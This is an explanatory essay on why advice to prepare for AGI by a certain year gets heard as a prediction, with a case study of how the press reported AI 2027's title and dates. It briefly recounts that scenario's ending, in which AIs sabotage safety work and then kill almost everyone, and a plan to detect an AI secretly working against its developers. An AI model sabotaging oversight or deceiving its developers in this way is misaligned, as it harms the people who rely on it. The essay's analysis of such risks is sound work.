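# When planning for early AGI is heard as predicting it: how the misreading happens and what it costs AI risk advocates

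## What a planning date is and how it differs from a forecast

A planning date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a year by which someone wants governments and companies to be ready for it, chosen because being caught unprepared would do so much harm. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though writers draw the line in different places. People who work on the risks of advanced AI often attach a year to their advice, as in "We should assume AGI by 2027." A listener may well take this as a timeline, an estimate of when AGI will arrive, and conclude that the speaker expects it in 2027. But the speaker may think that improbable and still want governments and companies to be ready by then.

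If 2027 ends without AGI, someone who forecast it by then was wrong, but someone who advised preparing for it may still have given good advice. Listeners who cannot tell the two apart will count the absence of AGI against both, and perhaps against AI risk advocates in general (the researchers, organisations and campaigners who argue publicly that advanced AI could cause catastrophe).

### Five things the sentence can mean

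As a *forecast*, the sentence is a claim about how likely AGI is by the end of 2027. A full forecast includes a probability, though in conversation people often say "likely" or "we expect" instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was forecasting when it told the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt (2025) examines that statement in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

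A speaker who uses 2027 as a *planning date* means that people should be ready for AGI by then, not that it will probably have arrived. Chorev and Predd (2025) use "assume" in this way in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They write that nobody can know AI's exact trajectory, and they ask national security officials to prepare whether they are bullish or bearish about the technology. Emergency planners have long worked this way. The British government's *National Risk Register* (2008) based prudent planning on a wide range of risks, not on a forecast that any one of them would occur. The current register covers 89 risks and sets a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, which the Cabinet Office describes as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". A plan can also cover a range of years. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* calls for a European preparedness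 report on the premise that AGI "could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier".

A *scenario* is a detailed story of one way events could go. Under the strict definition in *Annex I*, the glossary of the UN's climate panel (the IPCC), scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". Writers on AI do not always follow this definition. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a dated story and said their goal was predictive accuracy, so it is both a scenario and a sincere forecast. Adding detail also makes a story less likely to come true as written, so a reader can accept its date and doubt most of its events. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the five authors, recalled that the team gave the particular goals they had written for their fictional AIs perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

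A *target* is a date by which an organisation intends to achieve something itself. If the head of an AI company tells her staff to assume AGI by 2027, she may be setting the pace of work and may privately expect to miss the date. Outsiders have trouble telling a company's target from its forecast because the people naming the date are also trying to build AGI.

A *conditional forecast* gives a likelihood on a stated assumption and leaves open what happens if the assumption fails. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They mean, roughly, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Suppose governments impose a long pause in the spring of 2027 and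 the milestone does not come. The forecast has not failed, because its condition never held. (The authors urge just such a pause, so they are hoping to see their own condition broken.)

### Preparing for a year that will probably pass quietly

Calling an event unlikely while demanding preparation for it need not be evasive, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose a speaker gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Preparing takes 1 unit of money, effort or political goodwill. If AGI comes and nobody has prepared, the loss is 20 units. Without preparation, the expected loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3 units. Preparing takes only 1, so it is the right choice, and the speaker can recommend it while still saying that AGI by the end of 2027 is improbable.

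Weather forecasters use the same rule. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) consider someone who can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L from an event of probability p. That person should act when p is greater than C/L, which here is 1/20, or 5%. Anyone who accepts these values of C and L and puts the probability of AGI by 2027 above 5% should therefore want to prepare. Whether the probability is 15% or 60% doesn't change this decision, though it greatly affects whose forecast looks wrong in January 2028.

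Most preparations of this kind go unused. Suppose there are twenty unrelated hazards, each with the figures above. On average, three will strike. Preparing for all twenty costs 20 units, while preparing for none costs 60 on average, yet someone who only counts how many hazards struck will see about seventeen false alarms. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates the point with a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. Ord thinks ministers may treat uncertain AI timelines the same way.

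A sceptic can dispute the assumption that preparation removes the whole loss. If it removes only a quarter, the expected saving falls to 0.75 units and spending 1 unit is a mistake. The figure of 20 is also invented, and people who disagree about AI risk disagree about the real figure at least as much as they disagree about dates.

Naming the year in public can also make the speaker less trusted. Suppose she loses t units of trust if 2027 passes without AGI, which has an 85% chance of happening. The total expected loss then becomes 1 + 0.85t, and the exercise stops being worthwhile once t exceeds about 2.35. She could avoid the loss of trust by preparing without announcing a year, but an advocate whose whole job is to persuade a government can't stay silent.

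### The likeliest year and the 50% date

Even a plain forecast is ambiguous when reduced to a single year. Here are the same imaginary speaker's complete beliefs at the start of 2026. The numbers are made up, but their shape is common among AGI forecasters.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 11% | 15% |
| 2028 | 13% | 28% |
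| 2029 | 8% | 36% |
| 2030 | 5% | 41% |
| 2031 | 4% | 45% |
| 2032 | 3% | 48% |
| 2033 | 3% | 51% |
| 2034–2045 | 22% | 73% |
| After 2045, or never | 27% | – |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2033. The distribution is right-skewed because AGI can come only a little sooner than the peak, but it can come decades later or not at all. Although 2028 is the most likely year, the speaker thinks the chance that AGI arrives by the end of it is less than one in three.

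Her planning date is 2027, the year to be ready for, because the chance of AGI passes the 5% threshold during that year. If asked for "a year", she could honestly answer 2027, 2028 or 2033. A reporter who hears 2028 in one interview and 2033 in the next may write that she has pushed back her prediction, even though she has not changed her mind.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, defines mode and median this way. The group also separates readiness from prediction. In its view, people should prepare for AGI to come soon because it might, even though the group cannot confidently name the year.

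Ord's essay contains a real example. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had published a distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Forethought also gives the split by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The likeliest year thus fell in the current term while the likeliest term was the next one, so even "most likely" depends on how wide a slot the speaker has in mind. (Kokotajlo's view has since moved earlier. He is a co-author of the November update, in which Lifland and colleagues put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35–65%.)

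*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short online note from April 2026, explains that if there is any chance AGI never comes, the average arrival date is infinite or undefined. The writer guesses that most people are referring to the median when they give a timeline. One commenter replied that they usually think of the mode, the single most likely date, which makes their timelines sound shorter.

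### A real plan with a forecast inside it

One well-known planning statement is *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), published in January 2025. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI deception-testing organisation Apollo Research, calls it "plausible" that by 2027 an AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI laboratory with no loss of capability. On the path he lays out, AI systems handle machine-learning tasks of two to four hours in 2025 and eight-hour tasks in 2026. The replacement researcher follows in 2027, and in 2028 companies run between ten thousand and a million automated researchers and can automate roughly every knowledge-based job. The 2027 milestone is narrower than AGI in the usual sense, which on this path comes about a year later.

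These dates are Hobbhahn's own median, so he gives about even odds that the 2027 milestone will arrive on time or sooner. He asks readers with longer timelines only to treat the path as more than 10% likely, then writes, "Thus, there should be a plan." His argument for a plan relies only on the 10% and would hold without the even odds. He doesn't weigh the harm of being unready against the burden of preparing, but under the rule above, a 10% chance is enough whenever that harm is more than ten times the burden.

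Other assumptions in the post are purely for planning. Hobbhahn assumes no scientific breakthrough in the main methods for making AI safe, no major treaty or big new law in the United States or Britain, and no change in the basic design of AI systems. He also assumes that nobody will stop racing. The company in his thought experiment will follow his plan but will not accept more than three months' delay. He calls these assumptions "conservative" and makes them because he wants a plan for the worst cases. One commenter suggested that it would be more exact to call this a short-timeline plan that assumes governments stay out, and asked for a companion plan in which they step in.

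*What's the short timeline plan?* calls on companies, at a minimum, to protect the files that hold a trained model from theft and to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against them. Both measures would still be worth having if an AI that can replace a top researcher did not arrive until 2032. If 2027 ends without such an AI, a critic could fairly say that Hobbhahn's median was too early, but not that he had promised the event or that the case for a plan had collapsed.

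### When a complaint about a missed date is fair

A misreading occurs when a listener thinks the speaker made a more confident claim than they did. For example, the listener might hear "be ready by 2027" as "it will happen by 2027", drop the "if" from a conditional forecast, or treat the most likely year as nearly certain.

Many dated statements are sincere forecasts, and people who criticise those when they fail are not misreading them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in early 2025 that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". If 2030 ends without such systems, his forecast will have been wrong.

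If AGI doesn't arrive by a given date, how much that should count against a forecaster depends on the probability they gave. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI by the end of 2027 an 80% chance and another gave it 15%. If 2027 ends without AGI, the first will have given a 20% chance to what happened and the second 85%. A listener who trusted them equally beforehand should then favour the second by 85 to 20, or more than four to one. The same listener should favour a sceptic who said 2% over the second forecaster, but only by 98 to 85.

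It is sometimes unclear whether a speaker is giving a planning date or a forecast. A speaker who says "assume AGI by 2027" without giving a probability or a reason leaves listeners to guess, and is partly to blame if they guess wrong. Speakers may also be tempted to relabel a failed forecast as a planning date once the year is over. The best guard against this is what they put on record beforehand. Critics can also challenge a planning date on its own terms, by arguing that the chance of AGI by then was below the threshold for planning or that the preparations were useless.

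When a misreading does occur, the harm builds in steps. A speaker names a year with a condition attached, and the condition is lost in a listener's memory, a headline or a briefing for a minister. If the year ends without AGI, people who heard a forecast trust the speaker less. They may also trust her colleagues less, including those who never named a year, because outsiders judge the group as a whole. Audiences then doubt the next warning more, however good the evidence for it. In Forethought's essay, Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027. As of December 2026, there is already a record of the condition being lost, but 2027 has yet to pass and may not end without AGI, since the *AI 2027* team again expects decisive events that year.

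## Why listeners turn "plan for this year" into "it will happen this year"

Suppose an adviser tells a parliamentary committee, "AGI could arrive by the end of 2027. That is unlikely, but the government should have a plan ready by then, because being caught without one would do so much harm." She privately puts the chance at 15%, and that number is the only important thing she leaves out. A year later, many people who heard about her evidence may remember her as the woman who said AGI was coming in 2027.

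Psychologists and philosophers of language have studied several ways an audience can hear a hedged statement like hers as a stronger one. The studies below dealt with laptop batteries, climate reports, floods and health news, not AI timelines, so applying them to the adviser is an inference, and a safer one for some studies than for others.

### "Could" heard as "probably"

People tend to say that something "can" or "could" happen when they have an extreme outcome in mind. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) ran four experiments in which participants saw how a product feature varied and wrote natural sentences about it using "will" or "can". When laptop batteries lasted from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours, or 2.5, but *can* last 3.5. They often put "up to" after "can", and "at least" or "about" after "will". The pattern was the same for good and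 bad outcomes.

In a fifth experiment, participants understood "can" as "possible", yet they also thought that a statement about what can happen described a probable outcome. Teigen and Filkuková call this a communication paradox, because most speakers choose "can" for outcomes so extreme that they are quite unlikely.

*It can become 5 °C warmer* (Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle, 2018) later found the same effect in climate forecasts. In five experiments, in Norwegian and English, people saw graphs and statements about future warming and sea-level rise. They used "can" for the highest values, however probable those were, and believed that outcomes described with "can" had a substantial chance of happening. "Could", "may" and "possible" worked similarly. The finding has held across two languages and very different subjects, although two of the original researchers also worked on the replication.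 Bad outcomes may be especially prone to the effect. When Filkukova and Teigen asked people how common the effects of cosmetics and drugs were, participants thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits.

2027 is the earliest date the adviser finds credible, an extreme case like the battery that lasts 3.5 hours. A listener who takes "could" as these participants did will hear something like "there is a substantial chance of AGI by the end of 2027". The adviser might accept that wording, since 15% is a substantial chance of something so serious. But the listener won't know that she picked the year because it was extreme.

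### "Unlikely" heard as one in three

The adviser also said "unlikely", which ought to discourage her listeners from hearing a prediction. How much it does depends on the probability they attach to the word.

The best evidence comes from a study of how people read IPCC reports, which use a fixed scale of probability words. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report, four of which the researchers had reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each probability word, the IPCC's own range for one group and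 a narrower range for the other.

| Phrase | What the IPCC means | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without the numbers, typical readers did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Adding the numbers cut the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. Just having the table available helped much less. Three of the study's six low-probability sentences contained a double negative, such as "unlikely" followed by "will not", which may have raised some of the estimates.

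The main result has since held up on a much larger scale. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, surveyed 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, counted almost 11,000 valid responses to eight sentences. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers beside the words improved people's interpretations across all the samples. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

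This pull towards the middle raises low probabilities and lowers high ones. The great majority of people in the international study put "very likely" at around 70%, so a forecaster who thinks AGI very likely by 2030 will seem less sure than she is. Listeners exaggerate only warnings about improbable events, but a planning date is often such a warning. If the adviser's listeners resemble the Illinois volunteers, they will hear her 15% as about 33%. They still won't expect AGI in 2027, but they will think she considers it more than twice as likely as she does.

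She could add the number, which would help, but keeping "unlikely" still has a drawback. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that such negative phrases can make listeners doubt that a statement rests on good evidence and scientific agreement. A speaker who wants action may find that the word weakens her case and start leaving it out.

### What listeners infer from a single year

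The next morning the adviser has ten seconds on the radio. She says, "The government should have a plan ready for AGI by 2027." She has dropped both "could" and "unlikely", so her listeners must work out for themselves why she chose that year.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people do this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that people treat conversation as a cooperative activity and expect each other to give as much information as the occasion requires, to have evidence for it and to be relevant. These expectations let a listener infer things the speaker never said, which Grice called conversational implicatures. In one of his examples, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a driver says he is low on petrol, and someone replies that there is a station around the corner. The driver concludes that the station is probably open, since otherwise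 the reply would be no use to him.

A radio listener can reason about the adviser in the same way:

- She named 2027, when she could have named 2030, or "the next ten years", or no date at all.
- She knows the subject and is trying to be helpful.
- If she thought some other year more likely, it would have been more helpful to name that one.
- So she must expect AGI in 2027.

This reasoning is sensible except for its assumption that a year is worth mentioning only if the event will probably happen then. The adviser mentioned 2027 because the danger by then is already large enough to justify a plan. But nothing in her ten seconds pointed to that reason, and listeners are unlikely to examine their own reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people draw implicatures constantly and are mostly unaware of doing so. Adding "though I don't expect it that soon" would have blocked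 the inference.

Grice's account is philosophical, and the experiments that bear on this step tested something slightly different. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) gave consumers the same quantity in coarser or finer units, such as "1 year", "12 months" or "365 days". In four studies, people thought estimates in finer units were more precise and were more confident that they were accurate. The effect disappeared in two of those studies when participants had reason to doubt that the speaker was being cooperative in Grice's sense. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) point out that doubts about a speaker's expertise or trustworthiness also remove it.

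"2027" is more precise than "the late 2020s", so it probably sounds better informed. If these results carry over to dates, listeners who trust the adviser will be the most inclined to read too much into the year she names. Those who already think her a crank won't take the exact year as a sign of knowledge.

She could give a range instead, but people may then think she knows less. Løhre's *Wide intervals are perceived as uncertain* reports six experiments on how lay people see wide and narrow forecasts. A wide range is more likely to contain the truth, yet people tend to take it as a sign that the forecaster is unsure. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described the same trade-off decades earlier in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), where they observed that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful to a listener than one of 3% to 12%, even though the second is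 more likely to be right. A speaker who wants to be useful is therefore under some pressure to name a single year, and her listeners have some reason to think she means it.

### Detail makes an event seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman's paper is mainly about the conjunction fallacy. Two things can't be more probable together than either is alone, but people often judge that they are. In the best-known example, participants read a description of Linda that fits a feminist but not a bank teller. Most then rated "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller".

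Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts, which are closer to the adviser's case. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. But the average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

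Experienced forecasters were also prone to this error. That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete break in relations. No forecaster saw both versions of the question. Audiences, too, usually hear a scenario without a plainer version to compare it with.

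Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people naturally ask how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break fairly likely. People start from that high probability and do not lower it enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is.

One could argue, following Grice, that the participants were rating which statement was more informative, or that they trusted a speaker who offered details. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that a preference for informative statements plays a part, but they also found the error in bets, where neither explanation works. Students bet on which of several sequences of red and green would come up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was the same as another but with an extra green at the front, so it could not be more probable than the shorter one. Of the 125 students playing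 for real money, 65% still chose the longer one.

Later work supports the basic effect and shows that it varies a good deal with the setting:

- In a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, found the effect for Linda and failed to find it for a second character, James.
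- Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, ran three preregistered studies and still found the error among adults, both in judgements about people and in games with poker chips.
- *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that small payments for correct answers made the error significantly less common, and that it became much rarer when people could talk the problem over in twos or threes.

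The form of the question also affects how often people make the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many men out of 100 fitted each description in a health-survey problem, instead of what percentage did, the error rate fell from 65% to 25%. The three later papers used character sketches and games of chance, so they don't directly confirm the 1982 results on forecasts.

Now suppose the adviser attaches a two-page story to her written evidence. In the story, a company hands its research over to AI systems in the spring of 2027, a foreign rival rushes to catch up, and by November one of the two companies has AGI. Suppose she gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and thinks that if it does, there is a one-in-five chance it happens roughly this way. Her probability for the story is then 3%. A committee member who reads it may still find AGI in 2027 easier to believe,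 and forget the other ways the year could go, including the ones without AGI, to which she gives 85%.

This effect is easy to overstate. Among the forecasters in Istanbul, the added detail more than tripled the estimate but still left it below half a per cent. A good story probably wouldn't convince a committee that AGI was coming in 2027 if its members had no other reason to think so. This committee does have other reasons, because it has been told that AGI "could" arrive that year and has heard the adviser name the date on the radio.

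### From the press release to the news story

Most of the public will never read the adviser's evidence. They will read what a press officer and then a journalist made of it.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) traced this process for health research. The study collected 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. The study rated causal claims on a seven-point scale that treats "might increase", "can increase" and "increases" as successively stronger, so a claim that loses its hedge rates as stronger.

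| Type of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the release did | News stories containing it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim than in the paper | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell study presented as applying to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The universities seem to have gained little from it, since exaggerated releases did not attract significantly more coverage. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may have been independently tempted to exaggerate the same findings.

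Several of the same researchers repeated the work with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) found almost the same pattern for causal claims, which news stories exaggerated 82% of the time when the release did and 16% when it didn't. The result for animal research also held, but the result for advice did not. News stories exaggerated advice 49% of the time after an exaggerated release and 60% after an accurate one, a difference that could easily be chance.

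That failure matters here because the adviser's statement is advice. But the researchers looked for findings that had been turned into recommendations, whereas listeners may turn her recommendation into a finding. The closest match to her problem is the researchers' causal scale, which captures the loss of words like "might" and "can", and this is the part of their work that has been solidly replicated.

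Other evidence suggests that journalists are often more careful than their reputation. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) used a language model trained on human ratings to compare 6,586 findings in scientific abstracts and in the news. The news versions were on the whole less certain, partly because journalists replaced exact figures with vaguer ones. But journalists were also more likely to leave out scientists' expressions of doubt, like the adviser's "unlikely".

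Some readers will read a chatbot's summary instead. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten language models against the original scientific texts. For medical articles that experts had also summarised, the odds of an overly broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. Asking the models for accuracy did not help and seems to have made the problem slightly worse. The models differed widely, and Anthropic's Claude models stayed closest to the originals. All ten date from March 2025 or earlier, so today's rates may be quite different.

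The press officer at the adviser's institute has the two-page story and a transcript of her radio interview. He writes, "Government must prepare for AGI by 2027, expert warns." This is a fair summary of the interview, but it leaves out the word "unlikely", which she used with the committee. A journalist on a deadline reads the release, infers that an expert would name 2027 only if she expected AGI then, and looks at the story, which runs to November of that year. The journalist's headline, "Human-level AI will arrive by 2027, MPs told", also drops the advice to prepare, which was the only remaining sign that she was talking about preparation. Anyone who remembers that headline in January 2028 will check it as her prediction, although she never made it.

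## AI 2027: how a likeliest year became a deadline in the press

The adviser and her headline are invented, but something similar happened to *AI 2027*. It set its story in 2027 because that seemed the most likely single year for AGI, though its lead author thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of that year. Nine months after publication, newspapers were reporting that he had "delayed" his timeline for the destruction of humanity. His case is messier than the adviser's because he and his co-authors were making a forecast and had put the year in their title, while she was only saying when the government should be ready.

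### April 2025: a forecast told as a story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional AI company, OpenBrain. As Lifland summarised it for AXRP, OpenBrain's AIs come close to automating all coding in early 2027, and China steals the company's leading model. The AIs speed up the research that produces their successors, which speed it up further. By December 2027 this feedback loop, known as an intelligence explosion, has produced superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

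AI 2027 has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going despite signs that its AIs are sabotaging safety work, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and things turn out well. Lifland said the team wrote a second ending partly because a single one might make them seem more confident than they were.

In its foreword, *AI 2027* called its scenario a "best guess" but also "one of many possible futures", and compared the task to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027. It also said that it was not recommending anything. Unlike Hobbhahn's plan, which made assumptions purely for planning, *AI 2027* tried to describe what would actually happen.

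The AI Futures Project later listed the April 2025 median forecasts for AGI as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Both medians are for AGI in the strict sense of matching top human experts, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The year in the title, 2027, was the mode, meaning the single most likely year.

Readers who took *AI 2027* for a forecast were therefore right, and if 2027 passes uneventfully, the authors can't excuse it by saying they were only urging people to prepare. Readers were wrong if they thought the authors were sure of the year or sure that events would follow the story. Those who took 2027 as the date the authors expected were off by one year for Kokotajlo and four for Lifland. The error is small for Kokotajlo, whose view the scenario was meant to represent.

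AI 2027 also invited this kind of scrutiny. Its foreword says the team was "sticking our necks out with concrete predictions" so that people could judge years later who had been right. Critics who hold the team to 2027 are accepting that invitation, provided they also take account of how much probability it gave to later years.

### Why the title kept 2027

By the time the scenario was published, 2027 was no longer the median AGI forecast of its lead author, Kokotajlo. Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median was then 2027, and the team built the story around that year. In February 2025, two months before publication, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. He said at the time that the main reason was an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing, which the team also used in one of the technical forecasts it released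 with the story.

By then, moving the story's intelligence explosion to 2028 or 2029 would have taken "a pretty large amount of work", Lifland said, so the team left it in 2027. They all still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, or close to it.

When a reader asked online why the team hadn't picked 2029 or 2030, one co-author gave a fuller explanation. The scenario was supposed to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee. The co-author admitted that pushing for a later date, somewhere between the authors' views, would probably have been reasonable, and said they had given some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon. That last reason is about planning, and it may have slightly influenced a date that was mainly a forecast.

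Inertia explains the year in the story better than the year in the title, which the team could easily have changed. Kokotajlo has recalled that the team held a survey to choose a name. His first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post in which he made several successful predictions about AI. Colleagues had persuaded him that the title should be short and include "27". In hindsight, he thinks that of his three favourites, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better than *AI 2027*.

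He was answering a complaint from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky wrote that choosing the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people. He hadn't complained before publication because he didn't think it would help. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have picked another title if he had objected.

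Another participant in the discussion thought the title hardly mattered. If AI has made dramatic progress by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the name against the authors, and if it hasn't, the title "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. This seems right at the extremes but not in between. Suppose AI progress looks unremarkable to most people in January 2028 and AGI arrives in late 2029. The title would do its damage during the two years when people most needed to listen, and a later date would have avoided much of it.

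Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's name helped make readers focus on dates, more than the team had expected. He was glad that many people came to think AGI could arrive quickly, but some fixated on exactly 2027 or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median estimate. The audience was also far larger than the team had expected and, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), included Vice President JD Vance.

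### November 2025 to January 2026: newspapers report a delay

During 2025 the authors came to expect AGI later. In August, Kokotajlo's median moved to the end of 2029, and in November he described his view as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". On 22 November, more than seven months after publishing *AI 2027*, the authors added a paragraph to its foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They explained that they did not know exactly when AGI would come, that 2027 had been their most likely year when the scenario was published, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

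In December the group released a new forecasting model and a website showing its predictions. Several newspapers and magazines noticed that the dates were later than 2027. Inc said in its headline that an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 was changing his mind about the date. The Independent wrote of a "doom timeline", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left" before humanity's "terrifying end". The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

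"Delays" is an odd verb for a change of estimate. People delay things like trains and weddings, which have set dates that others rely on. The Independent used the same verb in its subheading, which said the forecasting model "has been delayed". This wording made 2027 sound like a deadline Kokotajlo had missed rather than the most likely of several possible years. The Mirror's "exactly" misrepresented the forecast even more, because its authors had never claimed to know the year.

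Inc's article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) opened by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the AIs kill people in only one of the two endings, in 2030. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, which may be where the month came from. Nothing in how the scenario was presented excuses this mistake.

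Other reports were more careful. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* kept the word "could" in its opening and described *AI 2027* as a scenario. The Irish trade site TechCentral.ie called human extinction "one possible outcome". But it also said that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and that this pushed superintelligence back to 2034. Even with these hedges, a reader would conclude that the group had moved its forecast back by several years.

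The AI Futures Project responded to the coverage in January 2026 with a list of errors. It accused the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror of implying that the authors had been confident of reaching an AI milestone in 2027. It also complained that the Guardian, the Independent, the Mirror and the Washington Post had compared the old mode with a figure from the new model that was closer to a median. These papers had also attributed the predictions on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when the site was showing results from the settings of Lifland, whose timelines were longer. Lifland told AXRP that the site gave his name right beside the graphs, and he guessed that journalists had credited Kokotajlo because he is better known.

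Together, these mistakes made a real change look much bigger. A reader who saw 2027 replaced by 2034 would have thought that Kokotajlo had moved by seven years. His median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a change of two to three years, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers were right to report as news that both men now expected AGI later, but the single most likely year had hardly moved. In the AXRP interview, Lifland put that year at around 2028 or 2029 for both of them, and said that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

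The word "delay" also describes little of the group's longer record. Kokotajlo's median forecast was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. It reached 2027 in late 2022 and stayed there for more than two years. The later dates that made the news in January 2026 reversed only a small part of this shift toward earlier dates.

The authors accepted some of the blame. They called the comparison between their old mode and new median "wrong, but tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. They also admitted that people other than journalists had struggled to follow how their views had changed. The concession was fair, because the mode was in the title, where everyone saw it, and a reporter on a short deadline would have had to search for the medians.

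### 2026: the authors grade themselves, and the dates come closer again

The dates and numbers in AI 2027 at least made it possible to check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by Lifland and Kokotajlo on 12 February 2026, compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened. They wrote that the effort they had put into "concrete, falsifiable predictions" was now useful because the results gave them another way of estimating when AGI would come. This was also their best answer to people who wished they had been vaguer, since a writer who says only that AI may transform the world in the coming decades avoids embarrassment but can't learn by comparing the forecast with events.

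They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace and that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Some of the individual results were:

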